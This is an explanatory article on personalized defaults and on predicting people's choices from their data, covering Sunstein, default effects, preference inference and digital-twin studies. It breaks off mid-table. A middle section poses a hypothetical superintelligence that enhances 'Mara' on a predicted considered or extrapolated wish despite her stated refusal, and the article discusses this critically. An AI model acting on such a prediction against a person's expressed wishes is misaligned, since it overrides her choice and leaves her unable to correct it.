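# Personalized defaults predicted from a person's own data and behavior

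## What a personalized default is and why it was proposed

A default is the outcome a person gets by taking no action. For a new employee who never returns the pension form, the default may be to be enrolled in the plan or to be left out of it. Opting out means acting to get a different option, such as by ticking a box or mailing a letter. A choice architect is whoever designs the setting in which people choose, including the default. Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices*, complained that many companies leave their defaults to a forms designer or a programmer.

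Most defaults are common defaults, which are the same for everyone in a group. A personalized default differs from person to person. Whoever sets it predicts what each person would choose, and that choice applies unless the person opts out. Scholars have proposed personalized defaults for pensions, insurance and privacy settings, and Porat and Strahilevitz have proposed them for inheritance. The best-known general argument for them comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who had recently run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), Sunstein predicted that personalized defaults would spread as data about people's choices accumulated, and he mostly welcomed this.

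His case for personalized defaults depends on people tending to keep the default they are given, and on their differing too much for one default to suit everyone. If people readily changed defaults that didn't suit them, a bad one would matter little, because each person could fix it with a click.

### Why defaults stick

In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania began requiring drivers to choose between a more expensive car insurance policy that kept the right to sue and a cheaper one that gave it up. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, while Pennsylvania made the more expensive one the default. *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) reports that 21% of New Jersey drivers ended up with the right to sue, compared with 70% in Pennsylvania, a difference worth about $140 million a year in extra insurance.

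Johnson and Goldstein found a similar pattern in an experiment on organ donation, which suggests that the Pennsylvania result isn't just due to a greater fondness for lawsuits there. Keeping the default and changing it took the same number of mouse clicks, yet 42% of people became donors when they had to opt in and 82% did when they had to opt out. So the default itself affects what people choose, and not only because keeping it saves effort.

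Sunstein gives three explanations for why people keep defaults. One is inertia. To leave a default, people have to think about the question and perhaps take a risk, and they can keep putting that off. Another is implied endorsement, where people suppose that someone sensible picked the default for a good reason. If so, people who distrust whoever set the default should opt out far more often, which gives researchers a way to tell endorsement from inertia.

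The remaining explanation is loss aversion. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and the default determines which changes count as losses. Sunstein tested this on about 150 law students, who imagined taking a job at a law firm for $120,000 a year. Half of them read that state law guaranteed two weeks of vacation, and named the largest pay cut they would accept for two more. The other half read that state law gave them those two extra weeks unless they agreed to waive them, and named the smallest raise for which they would do so. For the same two weeks, the median pay cut was $6,000 and the median raise was $13,000. The students were only imagining the job, but many of them would soon face a trade between salary and vacation.

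How much each explanation contributes is less clear. A later meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies), described in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, found only partial support for the prediction that defaults work better when they trigger more of the three.

Defaults also fail sometimes. In every American state, spouses keep their own names by default when they marry, but 80% of women change theirs. A British savings plan set a high default contribution of 12% of pay, and after a year only about a quarter of employees were still paying that rate. People with a clear preference opt out. But the freedom to opt out seems to protect people unevenly, because the employees who stayed at 12% tended to have lower incomes, and the rate was presumably hardest for them to afford. Sunstein guesses that they had too much else to worry about, or too little confidence in their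 own judgment.

### Sunstein's three-way comparison

A choice architect has three options: set the same default for everyone, set no default and make people answer (which Sunstein calls active choosing), or personalize the default. Sunstein says that nobody can rank these in the abstract, and proposes comparing them on two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and trouble of choosing, plus what the provider spends on explaining the options. Error costs are what people lose by ending up with the wrong thing. The best option is the one with the smallest total, which can be written as a formula given how often the predictions are wrong.

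Using the same default for everyone means people need very little effort to decide. Sunstein would set it to whatever most people would choose if they were adequately informed, so if 80% of informed people would pick green energy, the utility should enroll everyone in it by default. He adds that if 55% of people slightly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B, B is probably the better default. A common default works well for confusing subjects on which people mostly want the same thing, but badly for products like sneakers, where tastes vary.

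Active choice solves the problem in the sneaker example. It also overcomes inertia, since everyone has to answer, and protects people from a choice architect who is ignorant or self-interested. But it raises decision costs. Few people want to stand in a shop and pick every setting on a new phone, and on technical questions they may well answer wrongly, which raises error costs too. The burden can also fall on the people least able to bear it. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, a report on a seminar that Sunstein gave in Pennsylvania, opens with the American school lunch program, where the application was so onerous that many poor families never applied. When school districts began to enroll needy children without an application, up to 250,000 more children got free lunches.

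A personalized default is meant to spare people the effort of choosing while avoiding the errors that come from treating different people alike. In the abstract of a 2012 draft, Sunstein wrote that if the people who design the defaults can be trusted, personalized defaults would bring "almost all of the advantages of active choosing without the disadvantages". In the abstract of the published article, *Deciding by Default* (2013), he changed "almost all" to "most (not all)".

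### Where the prediction comes from

A choice architect can predict a person's choice from their own past choices or from those of similar people. Goldstein and colleagues had already divided defaults into mass and personalized ones in 2008. They call a default that repeats the person's own past choice a "persistent default." An airline uses one when it assigns an aisle seat to a passenger who has always taken one. Such a default can go wrong when the person has changed. For example, a hotel may give a smoking room to a guest who asked for one last time but has since quit.

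Predictions from similar people use traits like age, income or address. A pension plan might put employees over sixty into one mix of investments and employees of thirty into another. This requires no history with the plan, but the default will fit badly for anyone who is unusual for their age or income. Sunstein cites evidence that defaults of this sort can raise the probability of enrolling in the default plan by 60 percent, though it's hard to tell from that figure alone how much of the effect comes from a good fit and how much from people's tendency to stay with any default.

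In practice, the two sources are combined. Sunstein imagines a choice architect who knows what someone chose about privacy in health insurance and uses it to predict what they would choose about privacy elsewhere. The prediction starts from the person's own choice, but it most likely also relies on how other people's choices in the two domains are correlated. The same goes for the car website that shows a sporty steering wheel to a buyer who has just picked a powerful engine.

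Sunstein also points out that people do this to each other all the time. Spouses order for one another in restaurants, and part of being a close friend is knowing what to assume. (He admits in a footnote that people often make significant mistakes about what their family and friends like.)

### The conditions and a concession

Sunstein says that for personalized defaults, the prediction must be accurate, whoever sets the default must be trustworthy, and people must be free to opt out.

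How hard it is to predict the right default depends on how much is known about the person's past choices. A travel site with years of someone's bookings can do it easily, but a seller probably can't guess which privacy settings a first-time buyer wants on a new computer. People may also dislike how much the choice architect knows about them. Sunstein proposes letting people make an active choice about privacy, or giving privacy-protecting defaults to those who clearly care about it.

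Trust is a concern because a choice architect can use what it knows about people to exploit them as well as to serve them. Sunstein recalls that a credit card company once offered him three free months of several magazines, and many years later he was still paying full price for them, though he didn't like them. He noticed when he was about to take a government salary.

Sunstein assumes that people can opt out of a personalized default with essentially no burden. Smith and colleagues argue that whether this is enough to keep their choice free depends on why they stay with the default. If they stay because opting out takes effort, or because they take the default for a recommendation, an easy way to opt out may be enough. If they stay because of a bias they don't know they have, they aren't free in the way that matters, even though they can opt out. Smith and colleagues also ask who is to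 blame when a tailored default doesn't fit, the firm with the poor algorithm or the customer who passively accepted the default. They don't settle that question, but they say of defaults in general that a firm can't simply blame customers for buying mistakes that its settings led to.

Sunstein concedes in a footnote that personalized defaults do not promote learning, and that active choice is better in this respect. Someone whose pension, insurance and news are all chosen for them never has to find out how pensions work. This concession matters more now that Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends "Choice Engines", AI systems that tailor their help to each consumer and leave the consumer free to choose otherwise, with legal safeguards against manipulation. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that judgment is like a muscle. People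 who accept good recommendations for a decade may lose the ability to tell when they should opt out, even though they remain free to do so.

Doerfler's *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, makes the opposite complaint, that Sunstein is "far too cautious". If the worry is that a film service will show science fiction fans only science fiction, Doerfler says, the service could build in a "diversity quotient" of, for example, two percent contemporary Scandinavian film. Doerfler adds that people who choose for themselves don't learn so much either, because they put on a Bond movie even when they could watch any film ever made.

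The point about Bond movies seems right for any streaming service, but the fix has a drawback that Doerfler doesn't address. A viewer who would never have picked the Scandinavian film gets it because someone thinks it would be good for them. That may be fine, but the selection no longer reflects a prediction of what they would choose.

Doerfler makes the same kind of argument about autonomy. Sunstein would not default people into voting for the party they chose last time, because he thinks voting calls for an engaged, thinking citizen. Doerfler answers that many actual voters are neither engaged nor thinking, and that many other people stay home, so he asks why a prediction shouldn't add their input. This is a good argument if the purpose of a vote is to register what people want. It is much weaker if the purpose is for citizens to make up their own minds, because inattentive voters already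 fall short of that and predicting votes doesn't get anyone to think.

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, asked people about predictive shopping, in which a system buys household goods for them without being told to. Most respondents preferred to choose actively, but Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly liked the idea. Sunstein attributed this to their age, while Doerfler suspects the reason is money. A Federal Reserve study found that 47% of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, and for them the timing of a $20 purchase is a real decision. Both explanations are guesses, but Doerfler's is a useful reminder that a choice architect can correctly predict what someone wants and still get the timing wrong.

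### Mara's offer

Toilet paper is an easy case because a wrong guess does little harm and the purchase doesn't change who the buyer is. A harder case involves enhancement and superintelligence. An enhancement is a change to body or mind that aims to raise ability beyond what health requires. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

In a hypothetical case, a superintelligence that holds Mara's whole record offers her a cognitive enhancement. She buys every new device, but she once declined an elective implant and has said that she would never alter her brain.

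A default determines what happens if Mara doesn't respond. Under a common default, everyone who doesn't respond might keep the brain they have. Under active choice, the superintelligence would ask her and wait for an answer. Under a personalized default, it would predict her answer and act on that prediction if she didn't respond. The prediction is difficult because her shopping suggests one answer, while the implant and her own words suggest the other. If the superintelligence looked at what similar people chose, it would still have to decide who counts as similar, because the people who shop like her may not be the people who resemble her as a patient.

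Suppose, though, that the superintelligence can resolve all this, that it has no stake in the result, and that Mara can opt out just by saying so. Sunstein's three conditions then hold about as well as they ever could, but Mara still hasn't said what she wants. If the superintelligence sets her default to the answer it predicts she would give, does it respect her, or does it decide for her?

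## What exactly is being predicted

The answer depends partly on what the superintelligence has predicted. "What Mara would choose" can mean her behavior if the offer reached her under the existing default, her answer if someone asked her outright, or her judgment if she knew the facts and had taken time to think.

Sunstein would set common defaults to what informed people would choose, so that the defaults reflect considered judgment, but he would base personalized defaults largely on records of behavior.

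### Three predictions about Mara

Suppose Mara leaves most official notices unopened. If the current default is that she keeps her brain as it is, a model of her behavior will predict that she keeps it. If the default were enhancement, the same model would predict that she ends up enhanced, because she wouldn't open that notice either. A default based on this kind of prediction just copies the existing one.

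If asked directly, she would say no in both cases, since she has said she would never alter her brain. But suppose she is picturing surgery, like the implant she declined, when the enhancement is really a course of pills she can stop at any time. Suppose also that she would say yes after a week of considering the facts. Then her considered judgment favors enhancement, whatever the present default is.

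| Prediction target | If the present default is to keep her brain as it is | If the present default is enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Keep | Enhance |
| Direct answer | Keep | Keep |
| Considered judgment | Enhance | Enhance |

These predictions could all be correct, so better forecasting won't settle which one should set her default. If Mara instead refused because she likes her mind the way it is, the news about the pills would change nothing, and her considered judgment would match her direct answer. So the superintelligence needs to know why she refuses, and it can't learn that just by looking at a list of what she has bought and declined.

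### The inversion problem

A model can predict behavior very well and still get the person's preferences wrong. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she limits herself by buying only small bags. Because she always finishes them, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. The pantry correctly predicts that she will eat them, but she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

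Kleinberg and colleagues use sonar to explain "inversion", their term for working backward from behavior to preferences. A submarine commander knows only how long echoes take to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. Similarly, inferring preferences from behavior requires a theory of how preferences produce behavior. More data can't replace that theory, just as a commander who knew no physics could record echoes for years and only get better at predicting the next echo.

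Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users and posts by white friends lower for Black users, even after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

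People may give a researcher the answer that sounds better, especially about race. But the researchers didn't find the same bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. Both findings fit the explanation Kleinberg and colleagues prefer, that the Feed model learned from quick, automatic clicks.

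Kleinberg and colleagues define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is close to a considered judgment. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". They suggest two ways to get a closer estimate. A company can compare quick actions like clicking with slower ones like reading to the end, or it can survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people. Neither method fully captures a preference, because even the slowest action in the data may still be partly automatic, and inferring anything more deliberate requires an assumption about human psychology.

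When they wrote, they knew of no formal technique for solving inversion problems. Researchers have since tried to infer motives as well as actions. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), for example, works from users' unstructured interactions. A superintelligence might be much better at this than anyone is now, but Mara's default would still depend on its theory of her psychology as well as on her record.

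### What choices under a default reveal

Defaults also make it harder to infer people's preferences from their behavior, since someone who keeps a default may want it or may never have dealt with it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much a researcher can still learn.

Suppose a company randomly assigns each new employee either plan A or plan B as the default. When A is the default, 80% end up with A. When B is the default, 30% do. That 30% opted out of B to get A, so they would presumably have taken A under either default. Likewise, the 20% who leave A for B would take B either way. The remaining 50% end up with whichever plan is the default.

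If *a* is the share who take A when A is the default, and *b* is the share who take A when B is the default, then:

- the share who choose the same plan under both defaults is *b* + (1 − *a*), here 30% + 20% = 50%;
- the share of those consistent choosers who prefer A is *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*), here 30/50 = 60%.

This works only under three assumptions. The default must not change which plan people prefer, people who would choose the same plan under both defaults must really prefer it, and nobody can react against defaults by taking A only when B is the default. Under these assumptions, the share of all employees who prefer A must lie between 30% and 80%. Without the third, up to 20% of employees could be reacting against the default, and the range widens to between 10% and 100%.

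Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. The share of new employees who enrolled rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. So 63.2% of new employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll.

The other 36.8% followed the default, so their choices don't show what they wanted. This is a problem for personalizing defaults, because these are the only people whose outcome the default decides. They are also hard to identify. In the example with plans A and B, out of every 80 people who have A when it is the default, 30 want it and 50 would have had B if it had been the default. An employee who never opted out could belong to either group.

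Goldin and Reck estimated what the followers at the firm wanted. If followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and income, about 71% of them wanted to enroll. If people follow the default because the choice matters too little to them to bother choosing, the figure is about 56%. Both estimates use the same data and differ only because they assume different reasons for following defaults.

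A better way to learn about followers is to get some of them to choose for themselves. Goldin and Reck suggest varying something that affects how carefully people decide but not what they prefer, like the complexity of the form. Suppose that with a simpler form, 60% take A when it is the default and 35% take A when B is. Now 75% choose the same plan whatever the default, up from 50%. Out of every 100 people, 25 have started to choose for themselves, of whom 5 want A and 20 want B. Most of the original choosers preferred A, so assuming that followers had the same preferences would have put most of these 25 people in the wrong plan. The experiment still doesn't reveal the preferences of the 25% who follow the default even with the simpler form.

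Some people who follow the default may have no preference. Goldin and Reck note that, if so, the analysis should cover only consistent choosers, who pick the same option whatever the default is. A personalized default for the others would have no preference to match, however good the model was.

Goldin and Reck's method also can't detect a mistake that people make under every default. The pantry's owner would probably eat the Doritos whichever bag came by default, and the method would count that as a preference for Doritos. Some philosophers suspect that people who consistently refuse enhancement are making this kind of mistake.

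### Is Mara's refusal a bias?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that much of the opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service.

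The reversal test is for people who think a change in one direction, such as an increase in human intelligence, would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether a decrease would be good. Most will say no, which implies that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a surprising coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord think these people need to explain it, and that if they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

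Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution may have already found the best ratio of heart size to body size. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement because switching to metric would cost too much. A change might also be too risky, or so large that it replaces the person with somebody else. Bostrom and Ord consider all of these reasons and conclude that none justifies rejecting safe cognitive enhancement. They point out, for instance, that human brains evolved when food was scarce and nobody needed to read.

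Bostrom and Ord also offer a "double reversal test". Suppose a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start unless somebody intervenes. Surely nobody should add more of the chemical to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the enhancement with no chemical in the water, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking it in that case would probably be good too.

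They are mostly concerned with consequences for society, but they say the test also works for individual decisions. Mara refuses a pill that would improve her memory, and presumably she would also refuse one that made it worse. Why should her current memory be the best one for her?

Mara might say that her present mind is her own. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something as good or better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept the ones he lost. Mara may feel similarly about her present mind. Nebel says that this reason to preserve what exists can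 be weaker than the reasons for enhancement. The double reversal test also challenges it, because by the time the poison clears, people have poisoned minds, which hardly anyone would want to preserve.

Nebel also points out that status quo bias appears even when people don't seem to lack relevant information, so telling Mara all the facts might not remove it. The superintelligence could model an ideal Mara who doesn't know which option is the status quo, but that would assume the status quo shouldn't matter to her, which is the point in dispute. Someone has to decide whether the informed and reflective Mara still favors the mind she has, and her default may depend on that decision.

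Or perhaps Mara objects to tampering with her memory and doesn't mind what it is like. Bostrom and Ord accept that a view like this can pass their test. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement because it increases parents' control over what their children are like. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence, so he isn't just defending the present level. Mara passes in the same way if she has given up coffee because she dislikes what it does to her head.

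Other critics question the test itself. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way to pass it. Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that inclinations like status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and a superintelligence might well offer such a change. The test therefore gives Mara a good reason to ask why she refuses, but it doesn't show that she would say yes if she were thinking clearly.

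### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a much more idealized target, a person's "volition", which he distinguishes from what the person decides. For example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B.

Yudkowsky goes beyond considered judgment and asks what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but examining his mind shows that he really hates Steve and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing isn't part of Fred's volition. He proposes that a superintelligence act on the wishes that humanity as a whole would share after this kind of extrapolation,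 but the same process could predict what Mara alone would wish for.

He describes three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide. "Spread" means it has no single predictable result, for example because Mara might become either of two quite different people. "Muddle" means her wishes conflict, so she would complain whether or not she got the enhancement. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The distance is short if she would agree as soon as someone told her about the pills, longer if she would need years of education first, and longest if she would find the result incomprehensible.

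The extrapolation may also depend on how Mara is assumed to grow up. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game will turn out. The same person might have wanted either, depending on where they grew up.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should predict only a short distance from what the friend wants now. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. (In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and did things on his behalf.) He says a superintelligence needs different precautions and should be more cautious about acting on a predicted yes than on a predicted no. If people's distant future selves loved cheesecake for reasons nobody today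 could understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. So the superintelligence shouldn't enhance Mara just because some version of her that she can't understand would approve. Later in the same essay, though, Yudkowsky doubts whether such rules belong in the initial design.

### How anyone could tell that a prediction was wrong

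The superintelligence can check a prediction that Mara will leave the notice unopened by waiting to see if she does, and a prediction of what she would say if asked by asking her. Once she answers, it no longer needs the prediction in her case, but it can test its method this way on a sample of people and use it for the rest.

A prediction of someone's considered judgment is harder to check. Researchers can give some people the facts and plenty of time, then ask them what they prefer. Surveys and simpler forms do this to a small extent. But someone has to decide how much information and thought is enough, and they can't tell from the answers whether they decided correctly. If people still reject the predicted option after a week, a defender of the prediction can say that they needed a month.

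A prediction of Mara's extrapolated volition is about what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. When that version of her is very different from the real Mara, we can't check the prediction by asking, because that version doesn't exist. The real Mara might object, but this wouldn't refute the prediction, which isn't about what she would say now. Gratitude afterward wouldn't confirm it either, because the enhancement may have caused her to feel grateful.

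Idealizing the target removes the haste and ignorance that make behavior a poor guide to what people want, but it also leaves fewer actual choices that could show the prediction to be wrong. A choice architect can then more easily be mistaken without finding out, or attribute to someone's ideal self whatever suits the architect. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger, at least among humans, and says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests.

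## How well a person's own data predict their choices

Researchers usually test personal predictions against something they can check, such as what a person did or how they answered a question. Their results are therefore much better evidence of how well a model could predict Mara's behavior or direct answer than of how well it could predict her considered judgment.

Prediction accuracy varies a lot. A model given several of a person's past choices of the same kind can often predict the next one. But a model given only a general description of the person, even a very long one, may predict barely better than one with no information about them.

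### Building a prediction

An AI agent that books a flight may need the user's date of birth, card number and calendar. If it asks permission for every item, it might save the user little work. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which items a user would agree to share. It is a good example of how such predictions are usually made.

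In one study, about 200 Americans first created a record of their choices by training an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions in which the assistant requested data for a task, such as retrieving last year's tax details. They could tell it to always share the data, share it but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share it. They also gave their age, sex and education, and described their attitudes to privacy and AI.

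The record then needs a form that a model can use, called its representation. Wu and colleagues used two. The first is text that describes the user (a man aged 45 to 54 with a bachelor's degree, for example) and lists their past answers. The second is a large table with a row for each user and a column for each type of data in each context. A cell holds a yes or a no if the user has answered that request, and most cells are empty. This step can lose information, since the table has no place to record why a user refused.

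The system then uses two models. A language model reads the text and predicts a user's new answers from their old ones. The second model applies collaborative filtering, which many recommendation systems use, to the table. It finds users with similar answers and uses those answers to fill in a user's empty cells. The finished system gives the most reliable of these guesses to the language model as extra examples, so it combines a person's own past choices with those of similar people, much as Sunstein imagined.

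The language model gives a confidence score with each prediction. A designer can set a threshold and have the system ask the user whenever the score falls below it.

Researchers test the system on answers it hasn't seen, since a model that has seen an answer can repeat it. Wu and colleagues split the questions into five groups, gave the system the answers to four, and had it predict the answers in the fifth. They did this five times, holding back a different group each time.

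### Choices people make repeatedly

The system correctly predicted 85.1% of the unseen answers. Because 69.3% of the answers were "always share", this was only 15.8 percentage points better than predicting "always share" every time.

Most of the improvement came from past decisions. With only a user's age, sex, education and stated attitudes, the system scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting a yes. Adding the user's answers to one to four questions raised the score to 77.7%, and adding the full history raised it to 85.1%.

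An earlier system recommended permission settings for phone apps, and users accepted 78.7% of its recommendations (Liu and colleagues, *Follow My Recommendations*, 2016). This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the results from Wu and colleagues, because people may accept a recommendation they would never have chosen unprompted. In the Wu study, people answered without seeing any prediction.

When Wu and colleagues counted only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But these covered only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to handle the rest.

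Accuracy also varied between users. The system predicted every choice correctly for about one user in eight, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst, and was 49% for one person. This person was generally willing to share data about their home, travel and health, but tended to refuse requests about finance, shopping or their social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the system generalized wrongly from each group of answers to the other, predicting consent where the person refused and refusal where they consented. Mara's record is rather similar. She says yes to devices and no to implants, so a model that averages the two will be wrong about both.

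There are other reasons to be careful with the 85.1%. The requests were imaginary. When the assistant asked for data that a task needed, participants answered "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11% of the time. More than half the time, they told the assistant to ask again next time. Wu and colleagues left these answers out of the test, which makes sense if the aim is to learn fixed rules. But this means they tested the system only on answers from participants who had made up their minds, which are probably easier to predict.

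People were also bad at judging what data the assistant needed. When they wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that predicts their answers accurately will make the same mistakes on their behalf.

Past behavior also helps predict real decisions with money at stake. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records from 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, to test whether models could predict which side of a bet each trader would end up holding. Accuracy was 53.1% without any history. The best model reached 73.2% when it had a written profile of the trader's past behavior.

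In another test, models predicted whether a trader would next buy or sell. Accuracy was 52.9% without history and 75.4% when the best model saw the trader's recent activity. The same model reached only 69.1% when it was given the written profile instead. A summary can apparently capture someone's general leanings but leave out the details that determine what they do next.

### A long record and a new question

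A superintelligence that offers Mara an enhancement has to predict her answer from what it knows about her in general, because it can't look up her answers to earlier offers. Researchers have tested something similar with digital twins, which are models given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, by a team mainly from Columbia University. The researchers started with people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. They gave each person's answers to the language model GPT-4.1 to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, on topics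 ranging from sharing news stories to applying for jobs.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers about their personality and preferences scored 0.748 on average, while random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal data and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. Adding the hundreds of answers to the demographic facts therefore raised the score by only 0.002, which is small enough to be chance.

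The long record did help with ranking people. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans', which shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins who do the same. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation averaged 0.20 for twins built from the full record and 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts.

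Predictions can rank people better without becoming more accurate. In one example, two people from similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order. This could help a company decide which customers to call first. It is less useful for setting defaults, because both people can still get the wrong default when their order is right.

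The twins made systematic errors. Their answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. They did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Their answers were also more favorable to technology, and less opposed to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, than those of their human counterparts. A twin of Mara might therefore lean toward accepting the enhancement because of this bias rather than Mara's own views.

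One of the 19 studies tested defaults by giving the same 600 people two choices, with the defaults set at random. One choice was between a green energy supplier and a cheaper one. People chose green energy more often when it was the default, but their twins showed no clear effect. The other choice used Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation question word for word. The people showed no clear default effect, but the twins showed a large one. When being a donor was the default, 88% of the twins were donors, compared with 61% of the people.

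Peng and colleagues had slightly altered the green energy question, but they suspect that GPT-4.1's training data included the organ donation experiment. If so, the twins' organ donation answers reproduced a famous result instead of predicting what these people would do.

The twins predicted individual choices correctly 69% of the time for green energy and 58% for organ donation. Both rates beat a coin toss, as Peng and colleagues point out. But 59% of the people chose to be donors, so predicting "donor" for everyone would have been just as accurate as using the twins, which drew on 500 answers from each person.

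People may reveal more in an interview than in a questionnaire because they can explain themselves. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about subjects like their fears, their relationships and the compromises they had made, and followed up on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or whether to take a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later.

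A model that read the full interview got about 40.0% of the answers right, compared with 39.2% for the same model with no information about the person and 40.7% for giving the most common answer among the other participants. The sample is small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones.

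The interviews gave the model some information about participants' personalities. When it had two tries to guess each person's Myers-Briggs type, adding the tailored follow-ups raised its success rate from 33% to 54%. But this information didn't help it predict what participants would do in a dilemma.

Other interview studies have had more encouraging results. Peng and colleagues describe one in which digital twins of over 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews, reproduced their survey answers 85% as well as the people did when asked again. Su and colleagues don't think this conflicts with their own result, since a model may capture someone's attitudes fairly well and still predict poorly which of several reasonable things they would do.

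All these twins used general-purpose language models, which companies train mostly to be helpful, not to imitate particular people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained specifically for prediction on more than a million answers and choices. Chiron also learns to score people on 109 psychological traits. In one demonstration, the researchers invented a person and changed three of their habits from disorganized to organized, one at a time. Chiron's estimate of how much the person would enjoy keeping employee records rose steadily from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5.

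The main test used data from real people across 29 domains, most of them questionnaires. Chiron used some of a person's answers or writing to predict answers it hadn't been given. Its accuracy averaged 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The results for permissions (85.1%), the twins (0.748), Chiron (0.504) and the interviews (0.400) measure different things, so they don't show that permissions are the easiest to predict. Suppose a model's answers on a seven-point scale are always one point too high. The model would score 0.833 on the closeness measure that Peng and colleagues use, 1 on correlation with people's answers, and 0 if only exact matches count, as they do for Chiron and for nearly all the dilemmas.

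Random guessing also works better on some tests than others. It would get about half of all yes-or-no permissions right, but only a fifth to a third of most of the dilemma questions, which have three to five options. On the closeness measure, a model that always picked the midpoint of a sliding scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly, because it would be off by a quarter of the scale on average. Real answers aren't spread that evenly, but the example shows that a score of 0.748 means little without a baseline.

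It is more informative to compare scores within each study, with and without the person's record.

| What the model predicted | What the score measures | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to share data (Wu and colleagues) | Exact matches | 66.9% | 85.1% |
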